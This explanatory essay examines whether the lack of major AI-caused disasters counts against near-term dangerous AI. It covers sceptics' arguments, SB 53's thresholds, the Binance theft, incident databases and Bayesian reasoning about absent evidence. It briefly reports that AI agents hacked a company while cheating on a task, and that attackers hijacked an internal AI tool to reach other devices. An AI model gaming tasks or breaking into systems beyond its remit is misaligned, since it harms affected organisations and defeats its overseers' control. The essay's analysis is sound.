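# Does the absence of major AI-caused disasters so far count as evidence against near-term dangerous AI?

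## The argument and who makes it

As of December 2026, there is no widely agreed case of AI causing a disaster on the scale of a major industrial accident or an epidemic. Some commentators, officials and researchers take this as a reason to believe that dangerous AI is not close. They argue that if it were, something terrible would have happened by now, or its first signs would be obvious. Their opponents answer that a good record with past systems is little guide to the systems that companies are about to build.

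Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and other data and can write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build them. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, and permission to use them over many steps. It acts, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it finishes or somebody stops it. An agent can therefore do harm directly, unlike a chatbot, which does harm mainly through what people do with its answers.

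*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) distinguishes two routes by which AI might lead to human extinction, and the distinction is just as useful for smaller disasters. In the first, people cause the harm, either by accident or deliberately. Deliberate harm, such as developing a biological weapon with a model's help, is called misuse. In the second, an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, which is called misalignment. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish its task quickly is misaligned in this sense, even without anything like malice. Writers who fear catastrophic misalignment typically assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them. Misuse requires neither,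 since a model that was expert in virology but mediocre at everything else might be enough.

Dangerous AI means an AI system able to cause a major disaster, or to help someone cause one, whether or not it has yet done so. A major AI-caused disaster is a single event with mass deaths, or with damage in the billions of dollars, that would not have happened without the AI system's contribution. Near-term means within about five years, except where a writer gives another date. The clean record is the fact that no agreed disaster has happened so far. The difficulty is in using this record of events to judge what AI systems are able to do.

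### The argument in premises

Sceptics about AI risk tend to write for newspapers and blogs, and Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any academic work that set their arguments out with care. They rebuilt three popular ones as numbered premises. The argument from missing disasters is not among the three, but it takes the same treatment easily:

1. If dangerous AI were close, we would by now have seen large harms from AI, or clear precursors of them.
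2. We have seen neither.
3. Therefore dangerous AI is probably not close.

Hardly anyone could believe that premise 1 holds without exception. If it did, the argument would be valid and its conclusion would not need the word "probably". Its defenders can reasonably mean only that harms or precursors would *probably* have appeared, and that makes the argument invalid. A lottery example shows the problem: if a lottery is fair, Ann will probably not win; Ann won; therefore the lottery was probably not fair. Both premises are true of every winner of a fair lottery, so they don't establish the conclusion. The argument ignores how plausible cheating was to begin with and how likely Ann would have been to win if someone had cheated. A clean record likewise has to be weighed against what one would expect to see if dangerous AI were near and if it were not.

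Because premise 1 is about harms *or* precursors, the argument works only if both are missing, and this was easier to show in 2025 than it is now. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Roundup #87*, describes how AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face while cheating on a task. A defender of the argument can reply that only actual disasters count. This protects premise 2, but it turns premise 1 into the much stronger claim that if dangerous AI were close, it would already have killed many people or cost billions.

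A parallel argument starts from what AI systems still cannot do:

1. If dangerous AI were close, today's systems would already do long and difficult work reliably, or nearly so.
2. They still fail at much of it.
3. Therefore dangerous AI is probably not close.

The technologist Ramez Naam supplied figures for this version of the argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In early 2026, the frontier model Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at an 80 percent success rate, and extrapolations for later models are higher. Naam compared those extrapolations with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. Models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes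 at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour for unclear assignments, and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were too high by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam infers that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts. This does not imply that present systems are weak, and Naam calls their abilities impressive. Naam also concedes that even a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings, which steady exponential growth would soon make up. The argument therefore depends mainly on the further finding that task length inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

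### Disasters, precursors and transformation

People who say "it hasn't happened" may mean that AI hasn't caused disasters, that the precursors of disasters haven't appeared, or that AI hasn't remade society and the economy. They often switch between these claims without saying so, although the evidence for each is different and could support a different conclusion.

In June 2023, the essayist Rohit Krishnan was already citing the absence of AI disasters. In Big Think's *I'm a rational optimist*, he describes asking worried people what the models had done to terrify them and being told "Nothing, yet". A later essay, Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, develops the argument. Policymakers had proposed limiting the computation developers could use to train a model, on the theory that more computation meant more danger. Developers passed the supposed threshold anyway, and several Chinese companies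 released very large models, many with little safety training, but no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed. Krishnan grants that nobody can prove the future will be safe.

Richard Hanania (2026) supports this claim with history in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*. He argues that the risks of new technologies "usually manifest themselves quickly", since cars, aeroplanes, railways, guns and nuclear weapons all killed people as soon as they came into use. He excludes medical and health discoveries, reasonably, since a drug may take years to show its harm. The journalist Derek Thompson, describing the debate over whether AI is "normal", points out that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets, which is another possible disanalogy. An early car was about as dangerous on the day it was sold as it would ever be, but if AI systems keep gaining abilities, their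 early years may be a poor guide to the later ones.

The lack of disasters might also support optimism about outcomes without supporting the claim that dangerous AI is far away. Krishnan explains the lack of harm by saying that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would use it otherwise. Hanania compares the alarming AI incidents to crash tests on cars without seat belts or airbags. If both are right, disasters are unlikely *while the protections work*, but AI systems may already be able to cause one, just as a car with seat belts can still kill someone. Hanania accepts that there are reasons for concern and argues mainly for optimism about outcomes. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) is similarly modest, concluding that the incidents of 2026 justify prudence more than panic, "so far at least".

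The most explicit use of absence as evidence concerns the precursors of catastrophe. Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises two works from 2025 that foresee catastrophe from superintelligence. Both rely on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than human engineers at designing machines could improve itself repeatedly, possibly leading to a runaway "intelligence explosion". El Louadi looked for the links in this chain and found no sustained self-improvement without human direction, no strategic awareness, and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. Experiments in self-improvement gave modest gains for a round or two and then levelled off. Human researchers conceived every major design advance of 2023 to 2025. Performance rose smoothly with computing power, without suddenly accelerating.

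El Louadi writes that this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe". A Bayesian update is a revision of one's probabilities in light of new evidence. The conclusion is only that catastrophe through superintelligence is improbable, and El Louadi admits that data up to 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration. El Louadi also thinks AI does harm in other ways, and mainly complains that talk of extinction distracts from job losses, biased systems and the concentration of power. The argument does not cover misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen does not need an intelligence explosion.

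Slowing benchmark gains are weaker evidence than they look. El Louadi notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold, but gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100. The choice of precursor is a more serious problem. Sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement would be very nearly the intelligence explosion itself, so it would give little warning. AI that makes human AI researchers much faster would be an earlier and milder sign.

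That sign has since appeared, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week study of how Anthropic uses its own models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the researchers estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Humans still direct the work and use the models largely as research assistants, so this is not yet self-improvement in Good's sense. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs may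 explain much of the speed-up. Even so, anyone who became more sceptical in 2025 because this sign was missing should, by the same reasoning, now become somewhat less sceptical.

David Sacks, then White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, pointed to a different missing precursor in August 2025. "Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, using a slang term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Those narratives had forecast a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. Instead, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing separate strengths. This is a fair test of a definite prediction, which did badly. Sacks infers that power over AI will probably stay spread among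 several systems and firms, though he adds that "this could change". He does not claim in the post that AI cannot cause a disaster, and he suggests that the most likely bad outcome is an alliance of corporate and state power.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* and went a little further, taking OpenAI's new GPT-5 model as a sign against the more extreme scenarios in general, destructive or utopian. The clustering of models does not support so broad a conclusion, because it is evidence against one system running far ahead of the others but not against several companies speeding up together. If anything, having several near-equal models gives a would-be attacker more to choose from.

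Hanania discusses the absence of social and economic transformation in a second essay, *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026). The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They used "normal" for technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet, and meant only to deny that AI is something like a separate species. Hanania concedes that those who predicted that AI would get much better very fast "have clearly been correct", which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling: "Where is the growth? The job loss?" Hanania infers that forecasters can be right about capabilities and still be wrong about effects on the world. A conclusion about danger would also require that AI able to cause a disaster would transform the economy first. It might not, because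 businesses adopt new tools slowly and a single attacker with a capable model does not have to wait for them.

### Who thinks danger is near

Hanania returned to the subject that month in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. Hanania writes that people who think AI is a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to bring limitless prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. A critic Hanania quotes prefers to look at measurements of capability, which have risen exponentially.

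Some people in the industry are alarmed. On resigning from Anthropic in 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Prospect, which reports all three statements, objects that journalists seldom ask what such estimates are based on. Hubinger's estimate also covers a period twice as long as "near-term" as defined above.

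METR's findings persuaded others. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes them to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson now expects the full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but he has moved only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion to follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Mowshowitz also relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's remark, relevant to Sacks's argument, that companies have unreleased models stronger than any the public can use, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are counted.

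All of these people can accept that the record is clean, because they reject premise 1, the claim that danger this close would have shown itself by now. Most of the dispute is about whether they are right to reject it. The premise is weak if capable systems have been around too briefly, or have changed too quickly, for us to learn much from their record. It is also weak if years can pass between the appearance of an ability and its first harmful use, or if some dangers give no warning. Failed warnings from the past support the premise, though only people who survived the past can count them. Premise 2, that neither harms nor precursors have appeared, depends on what qualifies as a major disaster and on whether the break-ins of 2026 were precursors or proof that the remaining protections work. The version of the argument based on present limitations depends on a link between failing at long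 tasks and being unable to do great harm. The step to "probably not close" requires some way of measuring how strongly a non-event counts as evidence. Even if the conclusion holds, governments and companies still have to decide whether a lack of evidence is a good enough reason to wait.

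## What counts as a major AI-caused disaster, and what has happened so far

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using Binance's own AI system as one of their tools. The theft makes Premise 2 of the argument from missing disasters harder to accept. The loss is large enough to count as major, so whether the premise still holds depends on how much an AI system has to contribute to a disaster before we can say that AI caused it.

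### A legal threshold

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, provides one numerical threshold for a "major" disaster. It requires developers of the largest AI models to plan for "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines this as the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The exact threshold is a drafting choice, and an earlier version analysed by the California State Assembly set it at more than 100 people.

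The law covers fewer incidents than these numbers alone would. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it exempts lawful activity by the federal government. These limits may suit a law about what developers must plan for, but they would be odd in a test of whether AI has caused a disaster, because they would exclude a smaller model that helped someone kill a thousand people. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are more useful here than the rest of the definition.

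### Three senses of "caused"

In October 2025 a driver in Jiangxi, China, switched on a car's driving-assistance system and let go of the wheel. The car soon hit a lorry that had broken down in its lane, and three people died. The official investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, blamed the car driver for not watching the road while using the system. It also blamed the lorry driver for taking a defective vehicle onto the motorway and not giving proper warning of the breakdown.

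If "AI-caused" means AI was the sole cause, this crash was not AI-caused. If it means AI made a necessary contribution, the crash may qualify, since a driver without the system would presumably have held the wheel and might have seen the lorry. If a minor contribution is enough, the crash almost certainly qualifies.

The definition of a major AI-caused disaster requires AI to have made a necessary contribution. Requiring AI to be the sole cause would exclude all misuse, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, because misuse always involves a person. Counting any minor contribution would make the number of "AI-caused" disasters rise even if AI made nothing more dangerous. As AI spreads through offices and factories, nearly every disaster will have some AI in its history, just as nearly every one now involves email.

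That test has its own problem. Suppose a burglar climbs through a window using a ladder that a neighbour left outside. This burglary may have depended on the ladder, but if the burglar also had a crowbar, there would have been a burglary anyway. For judging whether AI is dangerous, it matters more whether *something similar* would have happened without it, because a tool that criminals could easily have replaced adds little to what they can do. California's phrase "materially contribute" avoids the problem by being vaguer, since a contribution can be material even if the harm could have been done another way.

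### The Binance theft

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) recounts the attack, based on Binance's own incident report. In June the attackers infected the computer of an engineer who was trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the breach had exposed information about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September the attackers posed as company executives who were hiring and tricked another employee into downloading a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices. On one device they found a permission to deploy software, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to run the script that launched the theft.

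Even after subtracting the roughly $2.85 billion that Binance has frozen or intercepted, the theft comes to about $3.45 billion, more than three times California's threshold. Binance has said it will absorb the loss instead of passing it on to customers, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), but that doesn't make the loss smaller.

AI clearly contributed to the theft and clearly was not its only cause, but it is much harder to say whether the attackers needed it. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal regards the hijacked tool as the new element. The fake recruiter, the infected installer, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission did not require a language model. This leaves open whether the attackers could have done without the tool at the one step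 where they used it. They had already controlled an employee's computer for some time, and the FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean state-sponsored unit, which would have been patient. Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many with similar tactics. Attackers who try this often may well have found another route, but so many failures also suggest that a step that worked was very valuable to them.

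What the theft shows about AI also depends on what the tool contributed. If the attackers needed only its access to other machines, ordinary administrative software with the same access would have worked as well, and the theft mainly shows a problem with permissions. If they needed its ability to plan or write code, the theft is much better evidence that AI itself has become dangerous. Segal emphasizes the risk from companies' own tools, which fits the first reading better but does not rule out the second. SB 53 would probably not count the theft on either reading, because people directed the attack.

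### Chatbots, weapons, outages and omissions

The parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026 are suing OpenAI, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists several similar allegations, and another that ChatGPT helped someone plan a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Courts may reject these allegations, but even if all of them are true, none of these events is a major disaster, because each involved too few people.

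These cases don't count as major disasters because the harm must come from a *single* event. If chatbots contributed to a hundred separate suicides over several years, the total would pass California's threshold, but there would still be no major disaster on record. Excluding such harm is reasonable when the question is about sudden catastrophe, but the claim that AI has not seriously hurt anyone is a different and much less plausible one.

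Military AI is a more serious challenge to the claim that AI has not yet caused a major disaster. Atherton's list includes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026, in which a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system was reportedly implicated. A strike on an occupied school could easily kill or injure more than 50 people, so this one may be large enough to count. The system's contribution was necessary if it picked out the building and officers approved the choice without checking, but not if it only sorted intelligence that pointed to the school anyway. Outsiders can seldom find out which happened, because armed forces keep such details secret. Under SB 53, the strike could not count if it was lawful, regardless of how many people it killed.

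Weapons that work as intended raise another problem. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, Ukraine has opened a database of more than five million combat videos to allied companies for training military AI, and the data have already helped to produce lethal AI drones. Deaths from such drones usually come from many separate attacks, and people who ask whether AI has caused a disaster usually mean accidents and crimes. Excluding war is defensible if the exclusion is stated, but a record that shows no disasters because it excludes war is not evidence that AI cannot kill people.

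The technology outages of November 2026 are a simpler case. One of them disrupted Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and AI assistant, Copilot, for more than 12 hours. Microsoft denies that AI caused the failure, and nobody has found that AI caused the other outages either. The OECD monitor nevertheless labels Microsoft's outage an "AI Incident", partly because Copilot also stopped working. Copilot's failure shows only that the outage affected an AI product, which isn't enough to count AI as even a minor contributor.

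AI can also contribute to harm by failing to prevent it, but such a failure is necessary to the harm only if people gave up some other protection because they relied on the AI. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that Coinkite used AI tools to review the software of its Coldcard bitcoin wallet, and that the tools missed a flaw through which thieves later took more than $100 million. The AI review's failure was necessary to the theft if it replaced a human review that would have caught the flaw, but not if the alternative was no further review. A far larger example from Atherton's list is Google's earthquake-alert system for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed tens of thousands, and better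 warnings from the system might have saved many of them, but those warnings would not have existed without the system either.

The following table applies California's figures for size together with each sense of "caused", and then the full legal definition.

| Event | AI as sole cause | AI as necessary contribution | AI as minor contribution | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | No | Unproven | Yes | Probably not |
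| Deaths alleged in chatbot lawsuits | No, too small | No, too small | No, too small | No |
| Strike on the Iranian school | No | Unknown | Possibly | Not if lawful |
| Microsoft outage | No | No | No | No |

The answer depends on the sense of causation only for the Binance theft and the school strike. In both cases, the middle column, which matters most, has no firm answer.

### What the incident collections count

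Collections of AI incidents might help settle what a few famous cases cannot. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors also search for cases. Its numbered incidents had reached 1783 by late October 2026, and it now lists the Binance theft as number 1817. The collection is growing faster than it was. Atherton counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 37 percent.

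The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, had about 19,000 entries by mid-November 2026, up from about 17,600 two months earlier. This is roughly ten times the other collection's total, mainly because the OECD's software searches news coverage automatically, with an AI system labelling what it finds, and because the monitor also includes hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm but have not. Recent entries include a Federal Reserve survey about risks to the financial system and a telephone scam in Greece that failed when the intended victim grew suspicious. Neither collection's total is a count of disasters, or even of serious injuries.

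Nor can such totals give a rate of harm. The number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and what share of the harm reaches the collection:

entries = use × harm per use × share recorded

A 37 percent rise in entries could mean that AI became 37 percent more harmful per use, that use grew by 37 percent, or that editors found more of the incidents that were already happening. If use doubled and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by nearly a third. We can't tell which of these happened from the number of entries alone.

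The share of incidents that get recorded can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Atherton, who edits the roundups, noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo and began searching older local press coverage. At least 15 of that quarter's 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The batch also includes events from as long ago as 2020. The OECD's observation that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news is also a poor measure of safety, because that share falls when journalists write more about AI's other effects.

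MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports, which adds another source of error. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert reviewers. Better sorting would help, but it could not recover incidents that nobody reported.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found the same gap in the wider evidence. They consider the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. They call the resulting choice for governments, between acting too early and waiting too long, an "evidence dilemma".

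Some of the missing information may exist but not be public. Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. The law requires reports only from developers of frontier models, so a company in Binance's position would not have to report a hijacked AI tool.

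Still, under-reporting is a bigger problem for small harms than for large ones, because more than 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss is hard to hide. But AI's role in a large harm can stay hidden. The day after the Binance theft, experts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. That changed only when Binance made its own disclosure four days later. People may also see AI where there was none. The Miami Herald reports that investigators at TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, thought AI had probably helped attackers steal almost $600 million in two thefts in April 2026, because the thefts were so sophisticated. Their suspicion is reasonable, but skilled thieves can also improve without AI.

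In another case, AI's role is clear but the damage is hard to measure. From September 2026, a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX, an AI framework for security testing, to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. In several cases it gained privileged access in under three hours. AI seems to have done far more of the work here than at Binance. But access to a computer system has no obvious price until somebody exploits it, and even if the losses eventually reached billions, we would have to decide whether to count hundreds of break-ins as a single event.

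### What experts expect

Expert judgement might fill some of these gaps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

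The experts were forecasting harm up to 2030, so their answers do not measure how much harm AI is doing now. The researchers first set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, then raised it, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The estimate they cite covers all cybercrime, with or without AI, and adds up a year of separate crimes, so it does not prove that AI has already caused a major disaster.

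On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments added no further protections. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that worried experts may have been more likely to take part. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but they used stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

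On the Delphi scale, the Binance theft is "severe", not catastrophic. The financial threshold for catastrophe is about 16 times the sum stolen, and no AI incident so far has come near it. A sceptic can therefore say without qualification that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the size these experts were asked to consider. For a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, the most defensible statement as of December 2026 is that outside war, no publicly known single event of that size has *demonstrably* depended on an AI system's contribution. The statement excludes war because targeting systems may have contributed to such events in strikes whose details are secret, and it says "demonstrably" because the thieves at Binance may have needed the AI tool.

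## When something not happening is evidence

Outside war, the Binance theft is the main reason to doubt that the record is clean. Even if the thieves did not need the AI tool and the record is clean, some people would refuse to conclude anything from it, on the principle that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The philosopher Christopher Stephens gives two famous uses of this slogan in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011). Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, applied it to the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan applied it to the failure to find intelligent life on other planets.

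The slogan is older than either of them. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1890s dispute about some boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had brought them as anchors. He asked where the glacier's terminal moraine was, the bank of debris that piles up at a glacier's front. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that there might well be one, and that a missing moraine would not rule out a glacier. He supported the second point with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

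Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered much of the country and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders as it melted. Bell answered that a sea that high would have left traces in countless places, and hardly any had turned up. His argument fits only a loose reading of the slogan, since a sea covering the country would almost certainly have left marks, even though a single moraine can easily be missing.

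### The Law of Likelihood

The principle behind Bell's argument is the Law of Likelihood. An observation O favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if O would be more probable with A true than with B true:

P(O | A) > P(O | B)

Here P(O | A) means the probability of O given A. The likelihood ratio, P(O | A) divided by P(O | B), measures how strongly O favours A over B. A ratio of 10 strongly supports A, a ratio of 1 supports neither, and a ratio of 0.1 strongly supports B. The law also applies to non-events, because looking for something and not finding it is an observation.

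Stephens gives the example of a bear that may have visited a cabin during the night. Suppose that bears come one night in five. In fresh snow, a visiting bear leaves tracks 95 percent of the time, and on 1 percent of the other nights the owner mistakes something else for bear tracks. If the owner finds no tracks, the probability of a visit falls from 20 percent to about 1 percent. Now suppose the cabin stands on bare rock, where a bear leaves visible tracks only 5 percent of the time. Finding none then lowers the probability only to about 19 percent. The same observation is much stronger evidence in snow than on rock. It would be no evidence if, as Stephens imagines, a friend staying at the cabin always covered up the tracks.

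The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the slogan using the Law of Likelihood in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His main example is the hypothesis that two species share an ancestor, which fossils of intermediate forms would support. In a comment on Sober's paper, *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), Michael Strevens imagines an expedition that completes its planned dig for such a fossil.

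Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particular intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had a 10 percent chance of existing if they do not. Fossils are rare, so even if the form existed, the expedition had only a 2 percent chance of finding one. The chance of a find is then 2 percent with a shared ancestor and 0.2 percent without, so a find would favour shared ancestry by ten to one. The chance of finding nothing is 98 percent with a shared ancestor and 99.8 percent without, a likelihood ratio of about 0.98. Finding nothing counts against shared ancestry, but so weakly that a palaeontologist could reasonably ignore it.

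According to Sober, the slogan is literally false, but in many cases a find was so unlikely that failing to make one provides almost no evidence, and treating it as no evidence does little harm. Doing so is a mistake where a find was likely, as with Bell's sea.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Sober's conclusion that absence always counts for something follows from the rules of probability. Let H be a hypothesis, E an event that may or may not happen, and ¬E the event's not happening. Then:

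P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E)

The probability of H today is an average of what it would become if E happened and if E did not, weighted by the chance of each. An average lies between the numbers being averaged, so if E happening would raise the probability of H, E not happening must lower it, as long as E was neither certain nor impossible.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence. The two shifts can differ in size. If E is unlikely, seeing it happen may raise the probability of H a lot, while seeing it not happen lowers that probability only slightly, because a small chance of a large rise balances a large chance of a small fall.

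Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) applies the rule to an argument by the California politician Earl Warren. In February 1942, Warren testified at a congressional hearing about whether Japanese Americans were a threat. A questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought it suggested that a secret organisation, or fifth column, was waiting for the right moment. But a fifth column might commit sabotage, and people who are not saboteurs will not, so the absence of sabotage was more probable if there was no fifth column. If the absence of sabotage had been evidence of a fifth column, an act of sabotage would have been evidence against one, which Warren surely would not have accepted.

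Anyone who would treat a major AI-caused disaster as a reason for more alarm has to treat the absence of one so far as a reason for less, however slight. They can't call that absence irrelevant or treat it as a sign of danger. Likewise, a sceptic who would dismiss a disaster as a freak accident with no bearing on whether AI is dangerous can't cite the lack of disasters as reassurance.

The rule also limits how people may expect their own views to change. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who become much more worried about AI each time an impressive model appears, although they could have predicted that models would improve. Someone who now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent should think it at most 50 percent likely that their estimate will ever reach 2 percent, and at most 10 percent likely that it will ever reach 10 percent. Carlsmith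 thinks that people who consider catastrophe unlikely should generally expect their worry to fade. But their worry may rise first if they have to live through a likely and alarming stage, such as the arrival of much more capable AI, before learning that it ends well.

### The clean record in numbers

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 30 percent chance that dangerous AI is near, meaning that it already exists or will exist within a few years. This is her estimate *before* taking the clean record into account, since otherwise she would count the record twice. She thinks that if dangerous AI is near, there was a 20 percent chance that we would have seen an agreed major disaster by now. If it is not near, she puts the chance at 2 percent rather than zero, because people might wrongly agree that an AI system had caused a disaster it was incapable of causing.

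Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit Maria's estimates. Dangerous AI is near in 300 of them, and 60 of those have had a disaster, which leaves 240 with a clean record. It is not near in the other 700, of which 14 have had a supposed disaster and 686 have not. Our world is one of the 926 with a clean record, and dangerous AI is near in 240 of these, or about 26 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

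P(near | clean record) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 0.26

The clean record lowered Maria's probability for the hypothesis by four percentage points. A disaster would have raised it to about 81 percent, but she gave a disaster only a 7.4 percent chance, so the small fall balances the large possible rise when each is weighted by its probability.

Suppose instead that Maria had thought nearby danger gave a 90 percent chance of disaster by now. Then only 30 of the 300 worlds where danger is near would have a clean record, and the probability that danger is near would fall to about 4 percent. The table gives the results for these and two other values, with the 30 percent and the 2 percent held fixed.

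| Chance of an agreed disaster by now, if dangerous AI is near | Likelihood ratio of the clean record | Probability that dangerous AI is near, after the clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 18% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 4% |

The 2 percent matters much less. With the 20 percent estimate, changing the 2 percent to zero or to 10 percent keeps the answer between 25 and 28 percent. So disagreements about how strongly the clean record counts as evidence are almost entirely about how likely a disaster would have been by now if dangerous AI were near. Premise 1 of the argument from missing disasters is a claim about that probability, and in the version that mentions only disasters, it amounts to the claim that the probability is high.

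The starting probability affects the final probability but not the strength of the evidence. Suppose that David began with a 5 percent probability that dangerous AI was near and, like Maria at first, thought that nearby danger gave a 20 percent chance of disaster by now. The lack of disasters lowers his probability only to about 4 percent. Maria, with her 90 percent estimate, also ends at about 4 percent, but the lack of disasters lowered her probability much more. If David tells a newspaper that the lack of disasters has convinced him that AI is safe for now, he is wrong about his own reasons, because he was already convinced before he considered that evidence.

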